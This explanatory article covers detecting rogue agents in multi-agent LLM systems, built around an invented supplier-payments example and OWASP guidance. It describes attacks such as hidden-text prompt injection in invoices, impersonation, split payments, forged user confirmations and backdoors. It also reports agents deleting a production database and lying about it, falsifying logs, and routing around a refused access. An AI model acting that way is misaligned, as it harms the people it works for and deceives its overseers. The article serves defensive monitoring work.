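# Detecting rogue agents in multi-agent AI systems by monitoring their behaviour, inputs and outputs

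## What a rogue agent is and which defences OWASP recommends

A rogue agent is a member of a multi-agent AI system that acts outside its authority. An attacker may have planted it or taken over an agent that used to work properly, or the agent may have drifted from its task with no attacker involved. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a foundation that publishes free guidance on software security, defines the category in two December 2025 documents from its GenAI Security Project. It recommends defending against rogue agents by continuously monitoring how each agent behaves and checking its inputs and outputs.

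### A payments system with four agents

An agent consists of a large language model (LLM), instructions, a memory and some tools, and it chooses its own steps towards a goal. A tool is any function the model can call, such as a database query, a web browser or a bank's payment interface. To call a tool, the model writes the tool's name and the values to pass to it. Ordinary software then runs the call and returns the result as text, which the model uses to choose the next step.

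In a multi-agent system several such agents pass messages and tasks to one another, often under a coordinating agent that hands out the work. Take an invented company that pays its suppliers through four agents:

- The **invoice reader** opens the PDF invoices that arrive by email and extracts the supplier's name, the amount and the bank account.
- The **vendor checker** looks up the supplier in the company's database and compares the account number with the one on file.
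- The **approver** is the coordinating agent. It collects the results of the first two, applies the company's rules, refers anything above €10,000 to a human, and instructs the payer.
- The **payer** holds the only tool that moves money.

The payer acts on a message from the approver and never sees an invoice. The approver relies on messages from the invoice reader and the vendor checker. This division of labour limits what any one agent can do alone, but it also allows a false message early in the chain to lead to a bank transfer.

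The easiest way to produce such a message is prompt injection, which means placing text in an agent's input that the agent wrongly follows as an instruction. A fraudster could send the company an invoice with a line of white text on a white background saying that the supplier has changed banks and that the new account needs no further check. The invoice reader would process that line with the rest of the page. An LLM receives its operator's instructions, the user's request and any retrieved document as a single stream of tokens (word fragments), and developers have no reliable way to mark some tokens as commands and others as data, according to Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* (2026). OWASP links prompt injection to six of the ten categories in its list of agent risks. Prompt injection also ranks first in OWASP's 2026 list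 of risks for LLM applications in general, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*.

The researcher Simon Willison warns that an agent can leak data after a single injected prompt if it has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside, a combination he calls the "lethal trifecta". Meta's "Agents Rule of Two" allows an agent to have at most two of these properties without human approval. Each agent in the payments system passes this test individually. The invoice reader handles untrusted content, the vendor checker has access to private data, and the payer can send text out of the company in the reference line of a transfer. But the four agents together have all three properties because messages carry text from one agent to the next. A company that applies the rule agent by agent would miss this exposure.

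### OWASP's threat T13

OWASP's *Agentic AI: Threats and Mitigations* (2025) gives the fuller of the two definitions. Version 1.1 lists 17 threats, of which T13, "Rogue Agents in Multi-Agent Systems", covers malicious or compromised agents that "operate outside normal monitoring boundaries" and carry out unauthorised actions or exfiltrate data. OWASP adds in a second description that these agents exploit trust between agents, workflow dependencies or system resources to manipulate decisions, corrupt data or halt the service. They can stay embedded in a workflow unnoticed.

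OWASP illustrates T13 with four scenarios, three of them from finance, and each has a counterpart in the payments system. In the first, a rogue agent impersonates the approver and sends the payer fraudulent instructions that have bypassed validation. In the second, a rogue agent routes a fraudulent transaction through several agents with low privileges, so that fragmentary approvals replace a manual check. Splitting a €40,000 payment into five €8,000 instructions to the payer would have the same effect. In the third, several rogue agents generate so many tasks that they delay important decisions. In the fourth, one compromised agent has an "infectious backdoor" in its reasoning. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger occurs, and this one spreads to other agents through the first agent's outputs until the approval of transactions is compromised throughout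 the system.

These constructed cases would not be equally hard to detect. Counting tasks would reveal the flood, and the payer could detect the impersonation if it can verify who sent a message. The split payment is harder to detect because each of the five instructions is within the rules and only their sum is suspicious. According to SC Media, OWASP's other document raises the same concern, that a rogue agent may behave deceptively while its individual actions appear legitimate. Infosecurity Magazine's *Turning the OWASP Agentic Top 10 into Operational AI Security*, an opinion piece, goes further and argues that the most damaging cases often involve an agent doing something it was technically allowed to do. If that is right, a filter that judges one message at a time will miss many of the most damaging cases.

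OWASP recommends five measures against T13. Two of them, policy constraints (such as the €10,000 limit in the payments system) and continuous behavioural monitoring, restrict the agent's autonomy. The other three compensate for the lack of attestation, which is signed evidence, checkable remotely, of what software or model a machine is running. OWASP wrote in December 2025 that "[c]ryptographic attestation mechanisms for LLMs do not yet exist". It says operators can instead maintain an agent's integrity through controlled hosting environments, regular red teaming (attacking one's own system to find its weaknesses) and monitoring of inputs and outputs for deviations.

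The word "maintain" overstates what these three measures can do. Controlled hosting reduces the number of people who can swap the payer's model or rewrite its instructions. Red teaming shows how the payer behaves under the attacks the testers thought of. Input and output monitoring catches some of the effects after something has gone wrong. A company that does all three still has to infer from the payer's behaviour that the payer is running the right model. OWASP gives no figures for the five measures in the T13 entry, so a reader cannot tell from it how many rogue agents they would catch or how many false alarms they would raise.

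If rogue agents operate outside the boundaries of monitoring, as the definition says, more monitoring inside those boundaries will not find them. The recommendation therefore works only for a company that first knows which agents it has and records all of them.

OWASP is more specific in the playbook that accompanies T13. To prevent trouble, it would have operators authenticate and encrypt every message between agents, require several agents to consent to critical decisions, and limit which agents may talk to which. For detection it lists things to watch:

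- unexpected changes of role or assignments of tasks, as when the invoice reader begins to issue payment instructions;
- requests between agents that fall outside their normal behaviour;
- actions that one agent denied and a different agent later approved;
- unusually high volumes of operations, system changes or privilege escalations;
- contradictory decisions in similar cases, such as two invoices with the same fault of which the approver passes one;
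- sudden drops in an agent's trust score, a running measure of its reliability.

The playbook also has steps for what to do after detection, chiefly isolating the agent and revoking its privileges.

Few organisations may be ready for the continuous monitoring that OWASP recommends. Infosecurity Magazine's *OWASP Introduces Agentic AI Security Maturity Framework* (2026) describes OWASP's maturity scale, which runs from level 0, with minimal logging, to level 3. Organisations at level 2 keep logs but monitor them periodically, and only those at level 3 track drift and anomalies in real time. Ariel Fogel, a co-lead of the OWASP report that introduced the scale, said most organisations were deploying agents faster than they could govern them.

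### ASI10 and behaviour after divergence

OWASP's second definition is entry ASI10, "Rogue Agents", the last item in its Top 10 for Agentic Applications. OWASP (2025) said the list took more than a year of work, with input from over 100 researchers, practitioners and companies. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, describe version 1.1 of the threats guide as a minor update to match the new list. OWASP has since published other guidance, including a new Agent Control Standard in September 2026 and *Securing Agentic Applications V2* (2026) in November, but the Top 10 that OWASP (2025) published "for 2026" was still the current edition late that year.

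The two entries overlap but differ in emphasis. T13 covers malicious or compromised agents, and much of its text describes how they get in and whose trust they abuse. In *Agentic Security*, a set of slides by the list's co-lead, Sotiropoulos (2026) summarises ASI10 as compromised or malicious agents that "deviate from intended goals, collude, self-replicate, or hijack workflows", though the slide is still marked as a release candidate. He includes behavioural drift among the causes, alongside repeated injections and compromised components. Microsoft's *Addressing the OWASP Top 10 Risks in Agentic AI* also treats the entry as covering both agents that drift and agents that someone has compromised. The threats guide instead places agents that go wrong without malicious input under a separate heading, T7, "Misaligned & Deceptive Behaviors".

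PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI10* states the difference most sharply, though it is a vendor's paraphrase. It says ASI10 covers the loss of behavioural integrity once divergence begins, while other entries, such as the one on goal hijacking, cover the initial intrusion. One pattern it lists is unauthorised behaviour that continues after the defender has removed the malicious source. For example, deleting the fraudulent invoice would not be enough if the invoice reader had already saved the false bank details in its memory. Another pattern is an agent told to cut costs that deletes the company's backups because they cost money.

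ASI10's emphasis on divergent behaviour is more convenient for monitoring, because a detector can flag divergence without information about its cause. The investigator who follows up the alarm still needs to know how the divergence came about.

### Three origins and what each leaves to observe

**A planted agent** is one that an attacker adds to the system. OWASP describes an attacker who exploits weak access controls to create a new agent with legitimate inherited credentials. In a variant from Sotiropoulos, the attacker registers a fake agent under a copy of a real agent's descriptor, the record that identifies it to its peers, and the other agents begin to send the fake one coordination messages. In the payments system, the planted agent would be a second approver. The evidence mostly concerns identity, such as an agent missing from the company's inventory, two agents with the same descriptor,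 or a payer that takes instructions from a new sender. Behaviour is a weaker clue because a planted agent has no earlier legitimate behaviour to compare against, and in one of OWASP's scenarios a rogue agent imitates the interaction style and decisions of a legitimate one.

**A compromised agent** behaved normally before the compromise, so an investigator can compare its behaviour before and after. The cause may be an injected prompt, a poisoned memory or a tampered component. Help Net Security reports that postmark-mcp, a package for connecting agents to an outside service, had fifteen clean versions before its author added a line of code that leaked data. In March 2026, a compromised version of LiteLLM, which many agent frameworks use to reach their language models, was on a public software repository for three hours, and users downloaded it nearly 47,000 times. In cases like these, the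 change in behaviour may coincide with a recorded event, such as a version update, an email or a new memory entry. However, Sotiropoulos cites an attack on the memory of Google's Gemini in which the planted text influenced the agent's behaviour weeks later, and an agent with a backdoor may show no change until the trigger occurs.

**A drifting agent** leaves no hostile input or foreign component to find. OWASP's standard example is an incident at Replit, a company that offers an autonomous coding agent. According to Sotiropoulos, the agent generated a maintenance task that nobody had set, ran a command that deleted a production database, and then produced misleading responses instead of reporting the deletion. In the threats guide's slightly different version, the agent hallucinated a fake database, deleted the real one and produced false test results. Both versions include the deletion and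 the false reports afterwards. A monitor could have caught the destructive command, which no one had requested, and the mismatch between the agent's account and the actual state of the database. To see the mismatch, an operator needs a record that does not depend on the agent. In the payments system, the operator could compare the bank's own statement with the payer's report of what it has paid.

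### The dispute over the word "rogue"

Some security professionals would rather drop the term. In an October 2026 interview for TechRadar's *Calling an AI agent “rogue” is a dangerous way of deflecting blame* (2026), Bernard Montel, a field chief technology officer at the security company Tenable, argued that models have no agency, malice or free will. An agent that behaves unpredictably, he said, is almost always doing what its developers optimised it to do, but in a way they failed to anticipate. In his view, calling it rogue makes a software failure look like a rebellion and lets the vendor blame the agent. The term also distracts companies from strict permissions and network isolation, and regulators from enforcing liability. Montel places the responsibility entirely on people, with the developer responsible for the model's basic safety and the company that deploys the agent responsible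 for the access it grants.

Sotiropoulos presents the Replit incident under "Rogue Agents" and quotes Replit's chief executive as saying that the agent "hid it and lied about it". However, OWASP files the same incident under supply chain attacks in its threats guide and traces it to engineering decisions made by people: poor separation of test and production environments, tools without a sandbox and unvalidated prompts.

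But Montel objects to how blame is allocated, and does not dispute that agents exceed their authority or that companies should watch for it. In the same interview he calls for monitoring tool use for anomalies in real time, and for automatically cutting off an agent that suddenly starts making high-frequency API calls (requests to other software) or scanning local directories. His description also fits a drifting agent much better than one planted by an outsider.

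Defenders need a name for the category because they have to act before they know the cause. When the payer sends money to an unknown account, the cause could be an impostor, an injected prompt or a badly specified task. "Rogue" can be that name if it means only that an agent did something its operator had not authorised. Used this way, the word implies nothing about motive and leaves responsibility with whoever set the permissions. Sotiropoulos's advice to treat behavioural anomalies like insider threats is useful because an insider, like an agent, already holds valid credentials. The comparison is less helpful if it leads investigators to look for intent.

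### Measuring a detector

Four measures recur in research on detection, all calculated from the same four counts. Suppose the payments company processed 10,000 invoices, a rogue agent interfered with 50 of them, and a detector gave the following results.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Rogue cases | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Normal cases | 199 | 9,751 | 9,950 |
| Total | 239 | 9,761 | 10,000 |

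The **detection rate**, also called recall, is the share of rogue cases that the detector flags (40 of 50, or 80%). The **false positive rate** is the share of normal cases that it wrongly flags (199 of 9,950, or 2%). **Precision** is the share of alarms that are real (40 of 239, or about 17%). The **F1 score** is the harmonic mean of precision and detection rate, 2 × precision × detection rate ÷ (precision + detection rate), or about 0.28 here. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of its two inputs, so a detector has a high F1 only if both are high.

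Accuracy, the share of all cases that the detector classifies correctly, is of little use when rogue cases are rare. This detector's accuracy is 97.9%, which is lower than the 99.5% a detector would get by never raising an alarm.

Precision and F1 also depend on how common rogue cases are in the test. With the same two error rates, the same detector would flag 40 of 50 rogue cases and one of 50 normal cases, raising precision to about 98% and F1 to 0.88. An F1 score from a balanced test set is therefore a poor guide to how many false alarms a company would face in daily use, unless the researchers also report the false positive rate.

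A detector's measured performance also depends on what counts as a case. The table counts invoices, but a study may count single messages, whole traces (time-ordered records of an agent's inputs, outputs, messages and tool calls) or agents. A detector that flags one of the thirty messages behind a fraudulent payment has caught the payment, but if each message counts as a case, it may have missed most of the attack.

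## Recording what agents do and defining a deviation

Before a detector can identify rogue behaviour, someone has to record what the agents did and what they were authorised to do. Agent software does not do this well by default. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) cites a benchmark of audit logs in which every framework lost at least 30% of the evidence about causes under normal operating conditions.

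### What to record

Most records originate in the code around the model. Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, call this code the harness. It assembles the prompt, runs the tool calls, shortens the history when it grows too long, and reads and writes memory. They propose that the harness write a record whenever information moves, for example from a document into the prompt, from the prompt into memory, or from one agent to another. A company also needs records from the systems its agents touch. In the payments system, each record could reveal something different:

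| Record | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Prompts, including standing instructions | Someone has rewritten the payer's instructions |
| Retrieved documents and their sources | An invoice contains a hidden line of text |
| Outputs | The payer's report does not match the bank statement |
| Tool calls with arguments | A transfer went to an account that is not on file |
| Messages between agents | The payer took an instruction from an unknown sender |
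| Permission changes | The invoice reader has gained access to the transfer tool |
| Refusals by other systems | The bank rejected one account and the payer tried another |
| Network traffic | A connection exists that no recorded tool call explains |

Refusals are easy to leave out of a log because nothing seems to have happened. Chetan Arora, who teaches software systems and cybersecurity at Monash University, gave The Indian Express an example in October 2026. Australia's Medicare website denied access to an OpenAI agent that was gathering public data on medical spending, and the agent tried another route. Arora said the monitoring system should have treated that sequence as a red flag. A monitoring system can do this only if the same log records both the refusal and the next attempt, with their times.

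Agent logs often omit approvals and times. Shah and Kathrotia cite a study that replayed existing agent logs through a rule-based monitor. The logs rarely included approvals and never included timestamps. General rules caught most of the attack chains but also flagged 29.3% of the harmless runs because of these gaps. When a log omits approvals, a €40,000 transfer that a human approved looks the same as one that nobody approved.

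The harness should also record what it discards. On one test suite that Shah and Kathrotia cite, programs that summarise an agent's history kept an average of 17% of the user's constraints. An approver working from such a summary may no longer have the €10,000 limit in its prompt, so it could exceed its authority even without an attacker.

Recording the model's written reasoning is more contentious. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) records eight things about each action: the proposed call, the policy checks, any human approval, what actually ran, what changed, the sources the agent had read, the versions of the code, and who delegated the task. It leaves out the reasoning because it varies between providers and model versions, it raises privacy concerns, and the provider's contract may forbid customers to log it.

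Shah and Kathrotia tested how much fuller records help on 240 runs, half harmless and half containing a fault they had inserted, such as a reused approval or a summary that had lost a constraint. Checks on a log of tool calls alone caught 16.7% of the faults with no false alarms. Checks on records in OpenTelemetry, a common tracing format, caught 23.3% of the faults but also flagged 35% of the harmless runs. Checks on the fuller records caught 98.3% of the faults with no false alarms.

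However, the same two people designed the faults, the records and the checks, and the faults closely match the fields they had added. The test shows that a monitor cannot find a reused approval in a log that doesn't record approvals, but it does not estimate how often the checks would catch real rogue agents. Zero false alarms in 120 runs is also consistent with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 2.5%. In the invoice example, a rate of 2% made five out of six alarms false.

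Saving storage space is a weak reason to record less. The records in this test averaged 524 bytes, so a run with a thousand records produces about half a megabyte. The full text of prompts and documents needs separate storage, and screenshots need far more space, from hundreds of megabytes to gigabytes for a thousand steps.

### Keeping the log out of the agents' reach

An agent that can edit its own log can hide what it did. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that agents involved in the July 2026 attack on the AI company Hugging Face falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated, always on a small scale. Arora's figure of roughly one in five is higher because it counts the agents that tried to falsify transcripts.

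In ITPro's *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI*, Paul Cragg, chief technology officer of the security company NormCyber, advises companies to log every action at the system level, in a store the agent cannot alter, and never to rely on the agent's own account of what it did. In the payments system, the software that executes the transfer would write the log entry, and the payer would not have permission to change it.

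Hash chaining makes later changes visible. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from data, and in practice any change to the data produces a different one. In the design of *aiAuthZ* (2026), a system that authorises agents' tool calls from a separate machine, the hash of entry *i* is

h<sub>i</sub> = SHA-256(h<sub>i−1</sub>, i, content<sub>i</sub>)

where SHA-256 is a standard hash function. If someone alters entry 50, its hash no longer matches the value on which entry 51 depends, and a program that recomputes the chain finds the break. Bindschaedler and colleagues measured a median delay of about 48 microseconds per event for their full system, which detected every edit, deletion and reordering in their tests.

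An intruder with full control of the log could alter entry 50 and recompute every later hash, leaving a consistent chain. The operator can detect this only by comparing the chain with a hash saved elsewhere before the change, for instance in write-once storage, which locks files against changes. Bindschaedler and colleagues consider such storage sufficient for a company's internal audits. They recommend publishing hashes on a blockchain only for disputes between organisations that have not agreed on a neutral intermediary.

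None of this makes the entries true or complete. A hash chain preserves false entries as well as correct ones, and it contains no trace of events that never reached the log. The harness therefore has to establish where each piece of text came from. Shah and Kathrotia cite a test in which one planted line defeated a simple source check in most of the runs that the check would otherwise have flagged. For example, a fraudulent invoice could contain the words "source: supplier database". The defence is to take the source label from the tool call that returned the text and ignore any source named in the text itself.

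Logs that contain bank details also create a privacy risk. In *aiAuthZ*, the operator can erase the encrypted content of old entries while keeping their hashes, so the chain can still be verified.

### Stating an agent's authority

Even with a complete log, a monitoring system needs a definition of a deviation. Zack Korman, chief executive of the AI security company Embroidery, told ITPro that OpenAI had all the logs of its agents' recent break-ins but failed to catch them. Arora argues that a monitoring system "can only be as good as the boundary it checks against". He calls this boundary the "delegated-autonomy boundary", the point at which an agent exceeds the authority someone gave it. He warns that without a written boundary, companies will check their agents against a vague sense of good behaviour.

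"The payer should pay only genuine invoices" is too vague to test, because no field in the log says whether an invoice is genuine. A testable statement of the payer's authority would specify:

- **Who may instruct it:** only the approver.
- **What it may do:** call the bank transfer tool, using the supplier's account on file and the approved amount.
- **How much, and over what period:** up to €10,000 per supplier in any seven days without a human's approval.
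- **How often it may use an approval:** once.
- **What it must do:** return the bank's reference number for every transfer.
- **When the permission expires:** on a fixed date, unless someone renews it.

The seven-day period is there to catch split payments. Chu calls the general pattern semantic privilege escalation, in which an agent has authority to make each of its calls, but their combined effect exceeds that authority.

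The other items also address known weaknesses. An agent that retries a task or resumes after a crash may use one approval several times, so a system outside the prompt has to count the uses. The statement should include required actions because, on a coding safety benchmark that Shah and Kathrotia cite, agents failed to do something required more often than they did something explicitly forbidden. It needs an expiry date because, as Arora warns, an agent may slowly gain tools and access without anyone reassessing whether its original task still justifies them.

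Putting these limits in the agent's instructions is not enough. Shah and Kathrotia cite a study of instruction files in which 84–96% of the security rules had no matching control in the harness. They also cite an audit of three agent frameworks that restricted which tools an agent could use but, by default, did not check the arguments of each call. Such a framework could let a payer transfer money without restricting who receives it.

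### Written rules and learned patterns

A baseline puts the statement of authority into a form that software can compare with a trace. An operator can write the baseline as rules or have a program learn it from past traces.

Rules need an inventory of agents and tools, a list of permitted actions, and a log containing every field the rules use. They need no history, so they work from the first day and apply to a newly planted agent. Their main drawback is the expert labour they require, and they cover only what the experts thought of. Shah and Kathrotia cite a test in which the same fixed rules covered many attacks on some models and few on others.

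A learned baseline can capture patterns nobody would write down, such as the usual number of database lookups per invoice. It needs traces of the agents behaving properly, or the program will learn rogue behaviour as normal. It also needs enough traces to include rare but legitimate cases. Suppose 1% of the company's invoices are credit notes, which take a different route through the system. A random sample of 100 traces has a 37% chance of containing none (0.99<sup>100</sup>), and the detector may then flag every credit note. With 500 traces, the chance falls below 1%.

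The traces do not have to include everything in the log. The detector in *TraceAegis* (2025) uses only the inputs, outputs and order of tool calls, which an operator can collect at a network gateway without seeing the agent's prompts or reasoning. This suits a company that gets its agents from an outside vendor. According to *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (2026), the TraceAegis detector has a reported F1 above 0.94 but needs labelled templates for each scenario.

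Examples of rogue behaviour are scarce. *TrajAD* (2026) describes a lack of datasets that contrast normal agent runs with anomalous ones, and creates its own anomalies by altering correct runs. A detector trained on these may learn to recognise artificial errors that differ from what a careful attacker would do. Synthetic data can also misrepresent normal work. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* mentions another detector, built with 35,000 synthetic traces, that had a 66.7% false positive rate on benign data. At that rate, the payments company would get about 6,600 false alarms from 9,950 normal invoices.

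Rules should come first for the payer, because the company knows exactly which transfers it permits. Learned patterns are more useful for the invoice reader, whose normal work is harder to specify. Either kind of baseline has to span many sessions to detect slow drift. Chu cites a survey in which fewer than 20% of enterprise deployments monitored behaviour across sessions.

### Recalibrating after a change

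An agent's normal behaviour depends on its model, harness, prompt and tools. Shah and Kathrotia cite a comparison of coding agents in which token use per solved task varied by up to a factor of 40 between harnesses running the same model. A detector trained on one harness's token use could flag every run of another. A new prompt may make the approver request two vendor checks instead of one, and a new tool adds calls that no earlier trace contains.

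An operator needs to know which configuration produced each trace. Chu proposes an "agent bill of materials" that lists the model and its version, a hash of the standing instructions, the initial memory, and the version and permissions of each tool. This is not a ratified standard, but an operator can already store the same list with its traces. For a closed model, the operator cannot hash the weights and has to rely on the provider's version name.

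When an item on the list changes, the company can run the new configuration on a fixed set of old invoices, with the transfer tool disconnected, and compare the traces with earlier ones. It should review the differences before accepting them as normal. Automatically relearning what is normal after every update would be dangerous, because an update can bring in malicious code, as one did with postmark-mcp. Rules about authority should normally stay the same after a model update. A new model may word its messages differently, but it is still not allowed to pay an account that is not on file.

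### SentinelAgent's execution graph

Rules about single agents miss problems that arise between them. He, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *SentinelAgent*, represent a multi-agent system as a graph. Agents and tools are the nodes, messages and tool calls are the edges, and a workflow is a path along several edges. A static graph contains every interaction that the design allows, while a dynamic graph records what happens in a particular run. The payments system looks like this, with agents in round brackets, tools in square brackets and the human in braces:

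```
[mailbox] --> (invoice reader) --> (approver) --> (payer) --> [bank transfer]
                                    ^      ^
                                    v      v
[supplier database] <--> (vendor checker)  {human reviewer}
```

The company could write one rule for each level of the graph:

- **Node:** the payer may call only the bank transfer tool, and may send one supplier at most €10,000 in seven days without a human's approval.
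- **Edge:** an instruction to the payer must come from the authenticated approver and carry an unused approval number.
- **Path:** before any transfer, the trace must contain the reading of the invoice, a vendor check that found a match, and an approval, in that order.

Five €8,000 payments to one supplier in a week would break the node rule, and an instruction from a planted second approver would break the edge rule. If the approver follows hidden text in an invoice and skips the vendor check, the payment may satisfy both rules but will break the path rule. A payment to a fraudster who had first changed the account number in the supplier database would satisfy all three rules.

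SentinelAgent combines such rules with an overseer built on language models. First, an LLM reads the system's configuration and drafts lists of normal behaviour and likely attack paths, which human experts correct. SentinelAgent does not treat every unexpected path as an attack, because that would cause too many false alarms. During a run, the overseer builds the graph from the trace, checks permissions with rules, and uses existing safety models to look for prompt injection and tool misuse. If a path resembles a known attack, the overseer checks each node and edge again with a lower alarm threshold. If it still finds nothing, it refers the case to a human.

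He et al. tried this on two systems. The first was an email assistant with three agents. One attack email got the assistant to forward a malicious link, and another got it to disclose an appointment from the user's calendar. The researchers report that the overseer detected both attacks, and that it had to judge the content of the messages because the attacks followed the same paths as legitimate work. But they also list the step from the email classifier to the responder as a path deviation. Their description of normal replies includes the same step, so the graph alone could not have separated the attacks from ordinary email.

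The second system was Microsoft's Magentic-One, a general-purpose system in which one agent coordinates several others. Its agents opened a file or web page containing a claim that the contents could be read only by running a script, along with a forged conversation in which the user confirmed that the script was safe. The coordinating agent passed on the request, and another agent uploaded a local configuration file to a remote server. He and colleagues report that the overseer traced the whole chain of events. A rule that accepted approvals only from a separate approval log would have rejected the forged confirmation without needing an LLM to judge it.

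These are demonstrations on a few constructed traces. He and colleagues report no detection rate, false positive rate or processing overhead, and they do not compare the graph with a simpler monitor on the same traces. They acknowledge that detection depends on the quality of the policies and that maintaining the graph may take a lot of resources in large systems. The overseer uses language models and reads text that an attacker may have written, so that text could manipulate it too.

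## Checking each agent's inputs, outputs and tool calls

SentinelAgent's overseer applies rules first, then uses language models for cases the rules don't resolve. Other checkers follow a similar order because a rule costs almost nothing per call, whereas a strong language model may take half a minute and cost tens of cents to read one long trace.

### Fixed rules and schemas

A schema describes the form that a message or tool call must have. For the payer's bank transfer tool, it might require a positive amount in euros, an account number in the international IBAN format and an approval number. Before a call runs, ordinary software can reject it if it does not match the schema. A schema check covers only the form of the fields, so it cannot distinguish a fraudster's account number from a supplier's.

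Rules can also check the values in a tool call. The AI safety organisation Apollo Research sells a monitor for coding agents. Its technical page, *Watcher*, describes about 60 built-in rules that look for patterns in commands and file paths. Some allow harmless commands, such as listing the files in a folder, while others block any command that downloads a script from the web and runs it immediately. These rules add no noticeable delay.

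Pattern rules mostly go wrong when the risk depends on context. The command `git push`, which uploads code to a shared repository, may be routine work or a leak of trade secrets. A rule based on the command alone will either block routine work or allow leaks. Pattern rules work better for the payments company, which can check whether the account number in a transfer matches the number on file.

### Trained classifiers

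A classifier is a model trained on labelled examples to sort inputs into categories. Many classifiers for AI safety are guard models, separate models that read a prompt or response and return a safety judgement. *Agent Safety From Within* (2026) names Llama Guard, WildGuard and Qwen3Guard as examples. A guard model needs no access to the agent's internals and can be much smaller than the agent's model.

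Classifiers often fail when the task differs from their training. *LumiMAS* (Solomon, Yerushalmi Levi and colleagues, 2026) used toxic-bert, a small classifier for abusive language, to look for social bias in agents' answers. It took only a quarter of a second per decision and flagged 97% of the biased runs, but it also flagged 87% of the normal ones. A guard model built for content moderation could miss invoice fraud, because a polite notice of a new bank account contains nothing offensive or dangerous.

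Some developers now train guard models on agent traces instead. *AgentDoG* (2026) presents one such model and evaluates it on 500 complete traces from *ATBench* (2026), half of them safe. Human auditors reviewed all 500. The test set pairs safe and unsafe versions of a task and includes long traces in which the trigger comes late. Traces in R-Judge, an older benchmark, average only 5.28 turns.

ATBench has one verdict per finished trace and no labels for individual steps. A guard model could therefore score well without detecting a harmful action, such as a bank transfer, before the agent carries it out. *ToolSafe* (2026) addresses this by checking each tool call separately. It argues that earlier checkers, which rely on long chains of reasoning, are too slow to run at every step.

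### Distance from normal text

An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from a text, such that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The embedding model in LumiMAS turns each text into 384 numbers, which one can treat as a point in a space with 384 dimensions. A simple detector stores the embeddings of past normal messages and measures how far a new message lies from the nearest one. A common measure is the cosine distance between two embeddings *u* and *v*:

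d(u, v) = 1 − (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The distance is 0 when the two lists point in the same direction and 1 when they are at right angles. The detector raises an alarm when the distance exceeds a threshold.

This method needs no examples of attacks. If the invoice reader started writing about resetting passwords, its messages would lie far from anything in the store. The method is also fast. The part of LumiMAS that works on embeddings took 0.013 to 0.079 seconds per decision.

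The distance between a message's embedding and those of earlier messages indicates how unusual the message is, but is a poor measure of how dangerous it is. A new supplier's first credit note may lie far from all earlier messages even though it is legitimate. Two payment instructions that differ only in the account number have almost the same embedding, even if one of the accounts belongs to a thief.

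### Language models as judges

A judge is a second language model that reads part or all of a trace, with instructions on what to look for, and returns a verdict or a score. It can take context into account and explain its verdict to the person who handles the alarm, but it is the most expensive of the four checks.

Apollo Research's *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026) compares 16 models as judges. The researchers took real coding sessions and had a language model insert failures such as exposed passwords, unauthorised deletions and ignored instructions. Each judge scored the resulting 2,904 traces from 1 (no issue) to 10 (catastrophic). The best single judge, Claude Opus 4.8, ranked the traces in nearly the same order as the reference scores (rank correlation 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement) and cost $0.42 per trace. Gemini 3 Flash was the best cheap option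 at $0.04 per trace, with a median time of about 36 seconds.

At those prices, judging 10,000 invoices once each would cost between $400 and $4,200. The actual cost would probably be lower, because a coding session usually contains far more text than the handling of one invoice.

The judges had different biases. In one trace, an agent that should only have fixed a bug and written tests also ran a full production pipeline, which changed live data. The reference score was 8, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the trace 2 because the fix was correct and the pipeline had finished without errors. GPT-5.5 gave it 7. In another trace, an agent saved a website token that is public by design. The reference score was 2, but GPT-5.5 gave it 7. Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to overlook violations when a session looked like authorised work, which is a serious weakness against a rogue agent that holds valid credentials.

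Asking the same model several times barely corrects such biases. Averaging models from different providers works better because their errors partly cancel out, and two cheap models together often beat one expensive one. Judges from the same family tend to make the same mistakes; Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8, for example, agreed with each other more closely than either agreed with the reference. A company whose agents run on one provider's model therefore has reason to use another provider's model as the judge.

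These results measure agreement with reference scores that language models produced. Apollo's staff checked 100 of those scores by hand and agreed with 99, but they acknowledge that the reference may still contain systematic biases. Ignored instructions, the category closest to an agent exceeding its authority, were the hardest failure for most judges to score.

According to Inc. Russia, Simon Willison would rather rely on detailed network logs and conventional analysis than have one model monitor another, because a malicious model may suspect that it is being watched and try to deceive the monitor.

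### LumiMAS

LumiMAS combines measurements of what agents do with embeddings of what they write. Its logging layer records when the application and each agent start and finish, as well as every language model call, tool call and error. The log includes inputs, outputs, times and token counts. Most agent frameworks produce these events, so Solomon and colleagues could run the same layer on both CrewAI and LangGraph.

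LumiMAS calculates 35 performance indicators from this log each time an agent runs. They include total duration, the longest pause, the number of different tools, failed tool calls, tokens read and written, and repeated actions. An invoice reader stuck in a loop would have unusual values for several of these. For the semantic features, LumiMAS computes an embedding of each output from an agent's language model.

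The detector is an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input into fewer numbers and then reconstructs the input from them. If *X* is the sequence of features from a run, the calculation is:

Z = f(X),  X′ = g(Z),  error = mean of (X′ − X)²

Here *f* compresses the features into *Z*, and *g* reconstructs them as *X′*. Solomon and colleagues trained the network only on normal runs, so it should reconstruct those well and make larger errors on unfamiliar ones. They trained one autoencoder on the performance indicators and another on the embeddings. A third takes the two compressed versions joined together and reconstructs them, and its reconstruction error is the combined anomaly score.

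The score still needs a threshold, and Solomon and colleagues chose the one with the highest F1 on a validation set of 200 runs, half of them containing failures. The method therefore needs some known failures, although the networks learn only from normal runs. A balanced set also gives false alarms too little weight for a company in which nearly every run is normal. METR's *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) instead sets the threshold so that its monitor flags 5% of innocent runs.

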